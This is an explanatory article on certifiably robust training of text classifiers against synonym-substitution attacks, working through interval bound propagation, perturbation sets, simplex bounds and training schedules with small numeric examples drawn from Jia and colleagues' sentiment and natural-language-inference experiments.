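# Certifiably robust training of text classifiers against word substitutions

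## What does robustness to every combination of word substitutions mean?

Certifiably robust training is a way of training a text classifier so that, for many texts, one can prove its answer stays correct no matter which words someone replaces with listed near-synonyms. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

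The method addresses a weakness of neural network classifiers: a rewording that a reader would hardly notice can change the label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a review classifier in the ordinary way and examined reviews that it misclassified after rewording. The classifier correctly labelled one review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

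A developer could catch that failure by trying each replacement separately. Other failures appear only when several words change together. In another review from the same study, "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky", and the attack changed 15 words before the label flipped. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how often such combinations exist. Its search program flipped the label on 97% of the film reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs it attacked, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly beforehand. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a more recent search program of the same family.

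Training a classifier on examples of successful attacks leaves most of the exponentially many word combinations uncovered, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. Certification considers every combination, so it requires an exact definition of the full set.

### The classifier and its two tasks

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a word vector, a list of numbers (300 in Jia and colleagues' work). A separate program learns these vectors from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The network transforms the vectors, layer by layer, into a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

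Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an example whose correct label is known. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. The simpler zero-one loss counts mistakes, with 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Standard training reduces the average cross-entropy on the training texts as written, so it doesn't directly train the network to treat "found" and "discovered" alike.

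Jia and colleagues worked on two tasks. One was sentiment analysis, in which the classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The reviews come from IMDB, through Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the dataset's documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews gave the film at most 4 points out of 10 and positive ones at least 7. Reviews with scores in between are excluded, so replacing a single word with a synonym should rarely change whether a reader finds a review positive or negative.

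In natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the SNLI collection of 570,152 such pairs by giving people a photo caption and asking them to write new ones. In an example from their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". About 2% of the 10,000 test pairs have no label on which three of five annotators agreed, and Jia and colleagues tested on the remaining 9,824.

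Alzantot's and Jia's SNLI experiments both allow changes only to the hypothesis. Hypotheses average about eight words, against 229 for an IMDB review by Alzantot and colleagues' count, so there is much less to alter, but changing a single word can be enough to change the classifier's answer. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' examples, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is that a runner wants to head for the finish line. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the answer from entailment to contradiction.

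### The perturbation set and the robust loss

Write a text x as a sequence of words x₁, x₂, …, x_L, with correct label y. At each position i there is a substitution set S(x,i), the words allowed there, and it always includes the original word xᵢ. The perturbation set B(x) contains every text x̃ that one can form by choosing one allowed word at each position:

B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i }

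The number of possible texts is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. Jia and colleagues illustrate the definition with the six-word fragment "made one of the best films". "Made" may stay or become "accomplished" or "delivered", which gives three choices. "Best" has five (itself, "better", "finest", "nicest", "good") and "films" has four (itself, "movies", "film", "cinema"). The other words have no substitutes, so the fragment yields 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 texts.

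The product grows quickly. Twenty words with four choices each give 4^20 texts, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that classified a million texts a second would need about thirteen days to check them all. For the IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 combinations and a maximum of 10^271. At the same speed, checking every combination for the median review would take about 300 million billion years.

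Let f(x̃, y, θ) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on the text x̃. The robust loss at x is the largest value that this loss takes anywhere in the perturbation set:

robust loss = max f(x̃, y, θ) over all x̃ in B(x)

With the zero-one loss, this maximum is 0 if the classifier labels every text in B(x) correctly and 1 if it mislabels even one. The classifier is robust at x if the maximum is 0. Because B(x) includes the original text, a classifier that gives all the variants the same wrong label is not robust. Robustness is a worst-case standard, so one error among 10^31 texts is enough to violate it. Testing ten thousand random variants without finding an error shows that errors are probably rare, but not that the classifier is robust.

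One way to keep the number of possible texts manageable is a substitution budget, which limits how many words may change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used one on single sentences from film reviews, with synonyms from a paraphrase database. The largest perturbation set in their test data contained 49 texts for one replacement, 674 for up to two and 5,136 for up to three, so they could test every text. Jia and colleagues set no budget, so every word that has a substitute may change at the same time.

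### Which words may replace which

The definition works for any substitution sets, but a guarantee means little if the substitutes change a sentence's meaning. Word vectors are an unreliable source of near-synonyms because antonyms also occur in similar contexts and so can have similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. A sentiment classifier robust to these substitutions would have to give the same prediction whichever word appeared, which would make it much less useful.

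Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts already trained word vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first applies to known antonym pairs that are closer than a set distance, the second to known synonym pairs that are any distance apart, and the third to words that started as neighbours and move apart. The third penalty preserves most of the information in the original vectors. After counter-fitting with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two dictionaries, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", which is not a synonym.

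Alzantot and colleagues drew their replacements from these counter-fitted vectors, and Jia and colleagues adapt their method. For each word w, Jia and colleagues take a list N(w) of up to eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit, so each position has at most nine choices, including the original word. A language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is, then filters the list. A neighbour stays in S(x,i) only if putting it at position i lowers the log-probability of the surrounding window, six words on either side, by no more than 5. The counter-fitted vectors serve only to define the substitution sets, and the classifier itself uses a different set of vectors.

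The attack of Alzantot and colleagues replaces one word at a time, and looks up neighbours and language-model scores in the altered text before each replacement. A word can therefore change to a neighbour, then to a neighbour of that neighbour, and drift from its original meaning. One replacement can also change which substitutions are allowed at other positions. To limit these effects, Alzantot and colleagues allow changes to at most 20% of a review's words or 25% of a hypothesis's. Jia and colleagues instead compute every substitution set S(x,i) once, from the original text, and forbid replacing a word more than once. This allows far more words to change but keeps each within one substitution of the original word.

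It also makes the choices at different positions independent, which the method for bounding the loss over all combinations at once relies on. But the language model scores each candidate only with the original words around it, never with other replacements, so two replacements that read well separately may read badly together.

During training, Jia and colleagues drop the language-model filter and let any word in N(w) replace w. They wanted robustness to a broad set of changes rather than only to those that pass one particular language model's filter. Because the filter only removes words, a classifier that is correct on every combination of the unfiltered substitutions is also correct on every combination that remains when the filter is applied at test time.

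Giving each word the same vector as all its neighbours would make a classifier robust to every substitution these sets allow, but it would also remove much of the information needed to tell praise from complaint. Jia and colleagues found that, because neighbours have neighbours of their own, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would have to share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% have no neighbours.

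A network could also get a high robustness score on IMDB by relying on words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, which the attacker cannot change because they have no substitutes. Jia and colleagues prevented this by deleting all such words from the reviews before classification.

### Measuring what nobody can enumerate

Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed combination of word substitutions. IMDB reviews have too many combinations to check one by one, so Jia and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy instead.

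The upper bound is attack accuracy, the accuracy on the worst texts that a search finds. The search uses a genetic algorithm adapted from Alzantot and colleagues, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text and, over 40 rounds, combines and further alters the most promising ones. If the search finds a mislabelled version, the classifier is not robust on that text. If it finds none, a mislabelled version may still exist among the texts it never tried, so attack accuracy can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower.

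How much attack accuracy overstates robustness is usually unknown. Huang and colleagues could measure it because their perturbation sets were small enough to check exhaustively. They studied synonym replacements and also typing errors in which a character is replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three such errors. An attack called HotFlip found no variant that changed the classifier's answer, but exhaustive checking found one, in which "seen" had become "sern". Over the whole test set, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy under typing errors was 36.5% against HotFlip and 10.3% when every variant was checked. For synonym replacements, where the sets were far smaller, the two figures were 71.3% and 69.8%. The attack missed more when there were more variants to search, which is a concern for anyone relying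 on attack accuracy with 10^31 combinations.

The lower number is certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which a computation proves that the network labels every combination correctly. Let F be the set of losses that the network has on the texts in B(x), and suppose we can construct, without listing those texts, a set O that contains all of F and possibly other values. If the largest zero-one loss in O is 0, then the largest in F is also 0, so the network is robust at x. This verification procedure is sound, meaning that it never certifies a text on which some allowed combination causes an error.

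A classifier can be robust on an input without being certified. Suppose it calls a review positive when its score is above zero, and the lowest score that any allowed combination of substitutions in a certain positive review can produce is 0.4. The classifier is robust on this review. A bounding computation might establish only that the score never falls below −0.3. This bound is correct, but it does not exclude a negative score, so there is no certificate. The same bound could come from a review on which some combination does score −0.2. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that when verification fails, either the network is not robust on the input or the bound is too loose to show that it is.

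A certification procedure is complete if it certifies every robust input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. *NLP Verification* (2024) distinguishes verifiers by their outputs, which are true or false for a complete verifier and true or unknown for an incomplete one. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network. The certificates for word substitutions can be computed in a practical amount of time because they are incomplete.

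For any classifier, then, certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy, and certified and attack accuracy can be far apart. Jia and colleagues trained a simple SNLI classifier in the standard way and measured 2.3% certified accuracy and 40.5% attack accuracy. The classifier fails on 59.5% of the test pairs, either on the original or on a version that the attack found. It is provably correct on every version of another 2.3%. The remaining 38.2% are undecided. A stronger attack might expose failures on some of them and a tighter bound might certify others, but how many belong to each group cannot be determined from these two measurements.

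## How can one computation bound the loss over all combinations?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an interval for each quantity in a network, such as a coordinate of a word vector or the score of a label, instead of the single value that an ordinary pass computes. The quantity stays between the interval's lower and upper limits for every text in the perturbation set. IBP calculates each layer's limits from those of the previous layer, and the last pair of limits bounds the loss.

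*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes IBP as a simple application of interval arithmetic and cites work by Sunaga from 1958. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applied IBP to image classifiers. It assumes an attacker who can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, so the possible inputs already form a box. Word substitutions instead give a set of separate points, and many text classifiers use operations that those image networks lacked. Jia and colleagues therefore added rules for enclosing the points in a box and for bounding the additional operations.

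A very small classifier makes it possible to compare IBP with the exact answer. Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates and the text is "great film". "Great" (2, 1) may become "good" (1, 1) or "grand" (2, −1), and "film" (0, 1) may become "movie" (1, 0). The classifier adds the two word vectors to get (s₁, s₂) and computes

score = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) − ReLU(s₂ − s₁) + 0.5

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The classifier labels the text positive, which is correct here, when the score is above 0. The perturbation set has 3 × 2 = 6 texts:

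| Text | (s₁, s₂) | s₁ + s₂ | s₂ − s₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great film | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| great movie | (3, 1) | 4 | −2 | 4.5 |
| good film | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| good movie | (2, 1) | 3 | −1 | 3.5 |
| grand film | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2.5 |
| grand movie | (3, −1) | 2 | −4 | 2.5 |

The lowest score is 2.5, so the classifier is robust on this text.

### From words to boxes

Write φ(w)ⱼ for coordinate j of the vector of word w. For each position i and coordinate j, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

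lᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x,i)

Together these intervals form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the allowed vectors. In two dimensions, this is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. For "great" and its substitutes, the first coordinate lies in [1, 2] and the second in [−1, 1]. For "film" and "movie", both coordinates lie in [0, 1].

This step avoids processing exponentially many texts one by one. The amount of computation grows with the sum of the sizes of the substitution sets rather than their product. For example, twenty words with four choices each produce 1.1 trillion texts, but the calculation requires only 80 vectors.

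The drawback is that the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. For example, the box for "great" contains the point (1, −1), which takes its first coordinate from "good" and its second from "grand". In 300 dimensions a box has 2³⁰⁰ corners, while each of Jia and colleagues' substitution sets has at most nine words. All the later limits have to hold for the whole box.

### Through the layers

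Most of the computation in a network consists of affine layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Gowal and colleagues compute this through the centre m and radius r of each interval:

m = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u − l) / 2

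For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b, the new centres and radii are

m′ = W m + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. The new limits are m′ − r′ and m′ + r′. The radius needs absolute values because an uncertain input widens the output range equally whether its weight is 2 or −2.

Adding the two word vectors is an affine step. It gives s₁ in [1, 3], with centre 2 and radius 1, and s₂ in [−1, 2], with centre 0.5 and radius 1.5. The sum s₁ + s₂ has centre 2.5 and radius 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it lies in [0, 5]. The difference s₂ − s₁ has centre −1.5 and the same radius, so it lies in [−4, 1].

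Between the affine layers, the network applies an activation function to each number separately. Common ones such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows. Any such function σ maps the interval [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)], with no further loss of precision. In the example, the two ReLU outputs lie in [0, 5] and [0, 1].

The score subtracts the second of these outputs from the first and adds 0.5. Its lower limit is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and its upper limit is 5 − 0 + 0.5 = 5.5. The six actual scores, between 2.5 and 4.5, lie inside this interval. But the interval includes negative numbers, so IBP can't certify the prediction even though it is robust.

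### Products and softmax

These rules are enough for a plain feed-forward network or a convolutional one, which applies the same weighted sums to each short stretch of the text. LSTMs and attention-based classifiers need another rule because they multiply two quantities that may each change with the text, while the affine rule assumes fixed weights. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates a running memory, which it multiplies by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep. Attention gives each word a weight that depends on the other words, and it often computes the scores behind those weights as dot products of two vectors that both depend on the text.

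If one factor of a product is held still, the product is a linear function of the other and takes its extreme values at the ends of that factor's interval. The same holds with the roles exchanged. The extremes of z₁z₂ must therefore be among four corner values:

l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂

The smallest of the four corner products is the lower limit and the largest is the upper limit. For z₁ in [−1, 2] and z₂ in [3, 4], the corner products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so z₁z₂ lies in [−4, 8]. A dot product is a sum of such products, so Jia and colleagues bound it by adding up the lower limits and, separately, the upper limits.

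Attention turns its scores z₁, …, zₘ into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1. The weight of word c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the words. It is largest when z_c is as high as possible and every other score is as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ exp(lⱼ) ), summing over j ≠ c

lower limit = exp(l_c) / ( exp(l_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ) ), summing over j ≠ c

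Exponentials of large scores can exceed what a computer can store, so Jia and colleagues work with the logarithm of the weight and convert back at the end. The conversion is an increasing function, so the limits stay valid.

Each formula is exact for a single weight if the scores can vary independently, but the intervals don't enforce that the weights sum to 1. With two words whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight gets the interval from 0.27 to 0.73. The next layer's limits are then computed as if both weights could be 0.73 at once.

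Computing these bounds takes little work. An affine layer needs four matrix multiplications if the program uses lower and upper limits directly, and two if it uses centres and radii. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For a network with l layers of width w, Li and colleagues list computation proportional to lw² for intervals and to lw³ for several tighter methods. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews with a convolutional network in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

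### From label scores to the loss

A classifier with two labels can produce a single raw score s, as in the example. This score is called a logit and can be converted into a probability. The cross-entropy loss for a positive text is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which falls as s rises, so the lower bound on the score gives the upper bound on the loss. In the example, the upper bound is log(1 + e^0.5), about 0.97. The robust loss is only about 0.08, which is the loss on "good film" and on both texts with "grand". The zero-one loss is a step function of the score and can be bounded the same way. Its upper bound is 0 if the lower bound on the score is above 0, and 1 otherwise.

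With three labels, as in natural language inference, there is one logit per label. Gowal and colleagues build a worst case by giving the correct label y its lower limit and every other label its upper limit:

ẑ_y = l_y and ẑ_k = u_k for every k ≠ y

The cross-entropy of these logits is an upper bound on the robust loss. If l_y is greater than every u_k, the model predicts the correct label for every text in the perturbation set. The values in ẑ may come from different texts, and often no single text produces all of them.

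Gowal and colleagues recover some of that lost precision at the last layer. The prediction depends on the difference between two logits, and a difference of affine functions is affine, so they merge the subtraction into the final layer before computing limits. Suppose the correct label has logit h and another has h − 1, with h in [0, 3]. Separate limits for the two logits are [0, 3] and [−1, 2], which overlap, so they can't certify the prediction. The merged calculation gives h − (h − 1) = 1 for every h, so the correct label always has the higher logit.

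### Why the bound is sound

The proof follows an arbitrary text x̃ from the perturbation set through the ordinary network. The claim is that every number the network computes for x̃ lies in the interval that IBP assigned to that number.

This is true at the input by construction. The word at position i belongs to S(x,i), so each coordinate of its vector lies between the minimum and maximum over that set. If a later operation's inputs on x̃ lie in their intervals, its output also lies within its limits, because the rules above give limits that hold for all inputs in those intervals, including combinations that no text produces. Applying this argument to each operation in turn shows that the loss on x̃ cannot exceed its computed upper limit.

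The argument holds for every text in the perturbation set, so the upper limit is at least as large as the loss on each text, and therefore at least as large as the robust loss.

### Where the example loses its certificate

The gap between the true minimum of 2.5 and the bound of −0.5 has two causes, and the example is small enough that we can measure each one.

One cause is the box. If each word vector may be any point in its box, the vector sum can be (1, −1), which combines the point (1, −1) from the box for "great" with the point (0, 0) from the box for "film". Neither point is the vector of a word. The actual classifier, without interval arithmetic, gives this sum a score of 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, the lowest possible for any points in the boxes. The box lowers the bound from 2.5 to 0.5, which would still be enough for a certificate.

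The remaining drop occurs because IBP stores the two hidden values as separate intervals, which discards the fact that both depend on s₂. IBP subtracts the highest value of ReLU(s₂ − s₁), which is 1, from the lowest value of ReLU(s₁ + s₂), which is 0. But s₂ − s₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 2), and s₁ + s₂ reaches 0 only at (1, −1), so s₂ would have to be 2 and −1 at the same time. This lowers the bound by another 1, to −0.5.

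Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for this kind of loss in networks without activation functions. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and input radii r, the true output radius and the one computed by IBP are

true radius = |W₂W₁| r and IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| r

Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets effects with opposite signs cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, so they cannot cancel. The two radii are equal for every input box only if, for each input and output, all paths between them through the hidden layer have the same sign.

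The example fails this condition because raising s₂ raises the score through s₁ + s₂ and lowers it through s₂ − s₁. Without the ReLUs, these effects would cancel and the score would be 2s₁ + 0.5, with a true radius of 2 over the box. The IBP radius is 5. Both paths from s₁ have a positive sign, so IBP does not loosen the bound for s₁.

Mao and colleagues also draw a small ReLU network that is robust on a whole square of inputs. The wrong label's score stays at least 0.3 below the right one's throughout the square, but IBP can only show that it is at most 0.6 above the right one's. Such errors carry over from layer to layer. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the growing gap to the dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores, and mentions an alternative that can account for them by solving an optimisation problem for each bound. Linear relaxation,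 which bounds the network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs, also keeps some of the dependencies but takes more computation than IBP. A third option is to train the network so that its IBP bounds become tight.

### A simplex for a substitution budget

Another weakness of the box is that it ignores any limit on the number of substitutions. It allows every position to vary at once, so a certificate based on it covers any budget, but a small budget doesn't make the bound tighter. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) report that, for an LSTM trained to withstand one substitution per sentence, IBP verified 78.2% of the test sentences at every budget from one to six.

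Huang and colleagues use a different shape, a simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron to more dimensions. Each point in their construction represents a whole text, with all its word vectors joined into one long list. Let x₀ be the original text and p₁, …, p_M all the texts that differ from it by one allowed substitution. For a budget of δ substitutions the corners of the simplex, its vertices, are

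x₀ and x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀) for m = 1, …, M

When δ = 1, the vertices are the original text and the texts with a single substitution. A larger budget δ moves each substituted text's vertex δ times as far from the original, but adds no vertices.

This shape contains every text within the budget. If a text has k substitutions, where k is at most δ, its displacement from x₀ is the sum of the displacements of its k individual substitutions. The text is therefore a weighted average of the simplex's vertices, with weight 1/δ on each of the k scaled substitutions and the remaining weight, 1 − k/δ, on the original. A simplex contains all weighted averages of its vertices, so it contains the text.

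The first layer is then easy to bound. Over a simplex, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the vertices, and an increasing activation function doesn't change which vertex is highest or lowest. Huang and colleagues therefore pass each vertex through the first layer and record the largest and smallest value of each output. From the second layer on, they use ordinary IBP. The simplex requires only the single changes, however many changes are allowed, even though the number of possible texts can be far larger. For typing errors in their film-review sentences, the largest perturbation set had 206 texts for one error and 1,436,026 for up to three.

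In the example the vertices give these values of (s₁ + s₂, s₂ − s₁):

| Vertex | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| great film (original) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| toward good film | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| toward grand film | (2, −2) | (0, −4) |
| toward great movie | (4, −2) | (4, −4) |

For a budget of 1, s₁ + s₂ is at least 2 and s₂ − s₁ is at most 1, so the score is at least 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the prediction is certified against any single substitution. For a budget of 2, s₁ + s₂ is at least 0 and s₂ − s₁ is at most 2, so the bound drops to 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5. A budget of 2 allows every combination of substitutions in a two-word text, so this bound covers the same six texts as the box but is looser than the box's −0.5.

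Scaling counts the most damaging substitution δ times. Changing "great" to "good" raises s₂ − s₁ by 1, so the simplex for a budget of 2 allows a rise of 2, as though the same word could change twice. The box counts the largest change at each position only once.

We can compare the shapes more generally by looking at one affine output of the first layer, whose value on the original text is v. Let Dᵢ be the largest fall that a substitution at position i can cause, and Eᵢ the largest fall anywhere in that position's box, which is at least Dᵢ. The lower limits are then

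- exact for budget δ: v minus the sum of the δ largest Dᵢ
- simplex: v minus δ times the largest Dᵢ
- box: v minus the sum of all the Eᵢ

The simplex is tighter for this output when δ is less than the sum of the Eᵢ divided by the largest Dᵢ. For example, suppose a review has 100 replaceable words, one of which can lower the output by 1 and the others by 0.2 each, and the boxes add nothing, so that Eᵢ = Dᵢ. With a budget of δ = 3, the true largest fall is 1.4, while the simplex allows a fall of 3 and the box allows one of 20.8. The box is tighter once the budget reaches 21.

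The simplex suits a budget that is small compared with the number of replaceable words, particularly if those words have similar influence. The box suits attacks that may change most of the text, such as those Jia and colleagues consider. Both shapes shrink when substitutes have vectors close to the original word's, and Huang and colleagues certified more sentences after giving the network counter-fitted vectors. A program can also compute both limits for each output and keep the tighter one, since every text within the budget satisfies both.

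Neither shape gives the exact limit for a budget, but for an affine function that limit is cheap to compute. Xu and colleagues do so with dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer for a whole text from answers for its beginning. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value that the first i words can contribute when exactly j of them have changed, and let aᵢ be the weights for position i. Then

g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j) + aᵢ·φ(xᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min aᵢ·φ(w) }

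where the inner minimum runs over the substitutes for word i. The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. The smallest g(L, j) for j from 0 to δ, plus any constant term, is the limit for a text of L words. Xu and colleagues apply this to the linear functions that linear relaxation produces. Applied to the first layer of the example, it gives a lower bound of 1.5 on the score for either budget.

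The simplex succeeds at a budget of 1 partly because it passes the vertices through the first affine step before forming any intervals, whereas the box in the example was formed before that step. Jia and colleagues point out that a box can also be formed later, as long as the network is still processing each word separately. In the example, each word vector (v₁, v₂) can first be mapped to (v₁ + v₂, v₂ − v₁). "Great", "good" and "grand" then become (3, −1), (2, 0) and (1, −3), and "film" and "movie" become (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding the boxes around these two sets of points gives s₁ + s₂ in [2, 4] and s₂ − s₁ in [−4, 1]. The score is then at least 1.5, which certifies the prediction with both words free to change. The classifier and the six texts are the same, so the improvement comes only from the coordinates in which the boxes are drawn. Jia and colleagues' classifiers have a trainable layer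 between the original word vectors and the boxes, so training can adjust the coordinates to make the boxes fit well.

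## How does training on the bound differ from standard training?

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that make the ordinary loss as small as possible over the training texts:

minimise Σ f(x, y, θ)

Jia and colleagues add a second term, the upper limit u(x, y, θ) that IBP computes for the loss over the whole perturbation set:

minimise Σ [ (1 − κ) f(x, y, θ) + κ u(x, y, θ) ]

The weight κ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the formula reduces to standard training, and at 1 it includes only the bound. Jia and colleagues set κ to 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for sentence pairs.

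Gradient descent works for both objectives. A program computes the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the objective, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the objective. IBP uses the same kinds of operations as an ordinary pass through the network, plus some minima and maxima, so a program can differentiate the bound as readily as the loss.

### What each term rewards

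The gradient of the ordinary loss depends only on the words in the text. In the two-word example, "great film" has a score of 4.5 and a loss of 0.01, so standard training can barely reduce the loss further. The text doesn't contain "grand", so standard training on this example doesn't move that word's vector.

The bound also depends on the substitutes, because they set the edges of the boxes. It has two parts:

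u = robust loss + gap

The gap is the amount by which IBP overestimates the robust loss. Training can lower the bound by making the worst text less damaging, which lowers the robust loss, or by making the network easier to bound with IBP, which shrinks the gap. In the example, the bound of 0.974 is the sum of a robust loss of 0.079 and a gap of 0.895, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the gap.

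Suppose training moves "grand" from (2, −1) to (2, 0) and changes nothing else. In the box for "great", the range of the second coordinate shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. This puts s₂ in [0, 2] and s₁ + s₂ in [1, 5], while the upper limit of s₂ − s₁ stays at 1. The lower limit on the score is therefore 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

| | "grand" at (2, −1) | "grand" at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on "great film" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
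| Lowest score of any of the six texts | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust loss | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| IBP lower limit on the score | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IBP upper limit on the loss | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Objective at κ = 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The lowest score stays at 2.5 because "good film" still scores 2.5. The classifier was already robust on this text and the move does not make it more robust, but IBP can now prove that it is robust. The move does not change the exact robust loss, so it would not help a method that could somehow train on that loss, but it halves the objective of Jia and colleagues.

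Training can also close the gap by changing the network's weights. If it left "grand" where it was and removed the term ReLU(s₂ − s₁) from the score, the lower limit would again rise to 0.5, because s₂ would then affect the score along only one path. However, the network could no longer use s₂ − s₁ as evidence in any other review.

Training can move word vectors only by changing the trainable layer before the boxes, which is a linear map followed by ReLU. All words share this layer's parameters, so a change that brings "grand" closer to "great" also moves the vectors for the rest of the vocabulary.

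### Growing the boxes

Gowal and colleagues had found with images that the objective is easier to optimise if the permitted changes start small and grow during training. Jia and colleagues do the same by shrinking each box towards the original word's vector. A factor ε sets the size:

lᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε (φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − lᵢⱼ)

uᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε (uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ)

Each box grows from a single point at ε = 0 to its full size at ε = 1. In the original example, with "grand" at (2, −1), the lower limit on the score is 2.0 with half-size boxes and −0.5 with full-size boxes. The half-size limit serves only as an easier target for the network early in training. It certifies nothing, because the smaller box around "great" contains neither "good" nor "grand".

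For film reviews, ε and κ both increase linearly from 0 to their final values over 40 epochs (passes through the training texts), or 20 for the LSTM. For sentence pairs, this takes 35 or 50 epochs, depending on the model. Training then continues with full-size boxes, and Jia and colleagues keep the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy on a development set (texts held out from training). With standard training, they select by ordinary accuracy instead. The learning rate and other optimiser settings are the same for both kinds of training.

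An epoch takes two to four times as long as in standard training. The selection rule adds little time because IBP certificates are quick to compute.

Jia and colleagues trained each film-review model four times to see which parts of the schedule matter, measuring certified accuracy on 1,000 development texts. The bag-of-words model averages the word vectors of a review and passes the average through a small feed-forward network.

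| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full-size boxes from the start, κ grows | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Boxes grow, κ fixed | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both fixed from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Combining full-size boxes with a growing κ severely reduced the certified accuracy of two of the three models, the bag-of-words model and the LSTM. Both scored lower than a classifier that calls every review positive, which would be certified on about 50% of the reviews because about half are positive.

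Growing κ appears to be unnecessary. When the boxes are points, IBP is exact and the bound equals the ordinary loss, so the objective is the same for every κ. Growing the boxes is therefore enough to move gradually from standard to robust training. The small advantage of a fixed κ in the table could be chance, since a percentage measured on 1,000 texts can easily be off by a point or two.

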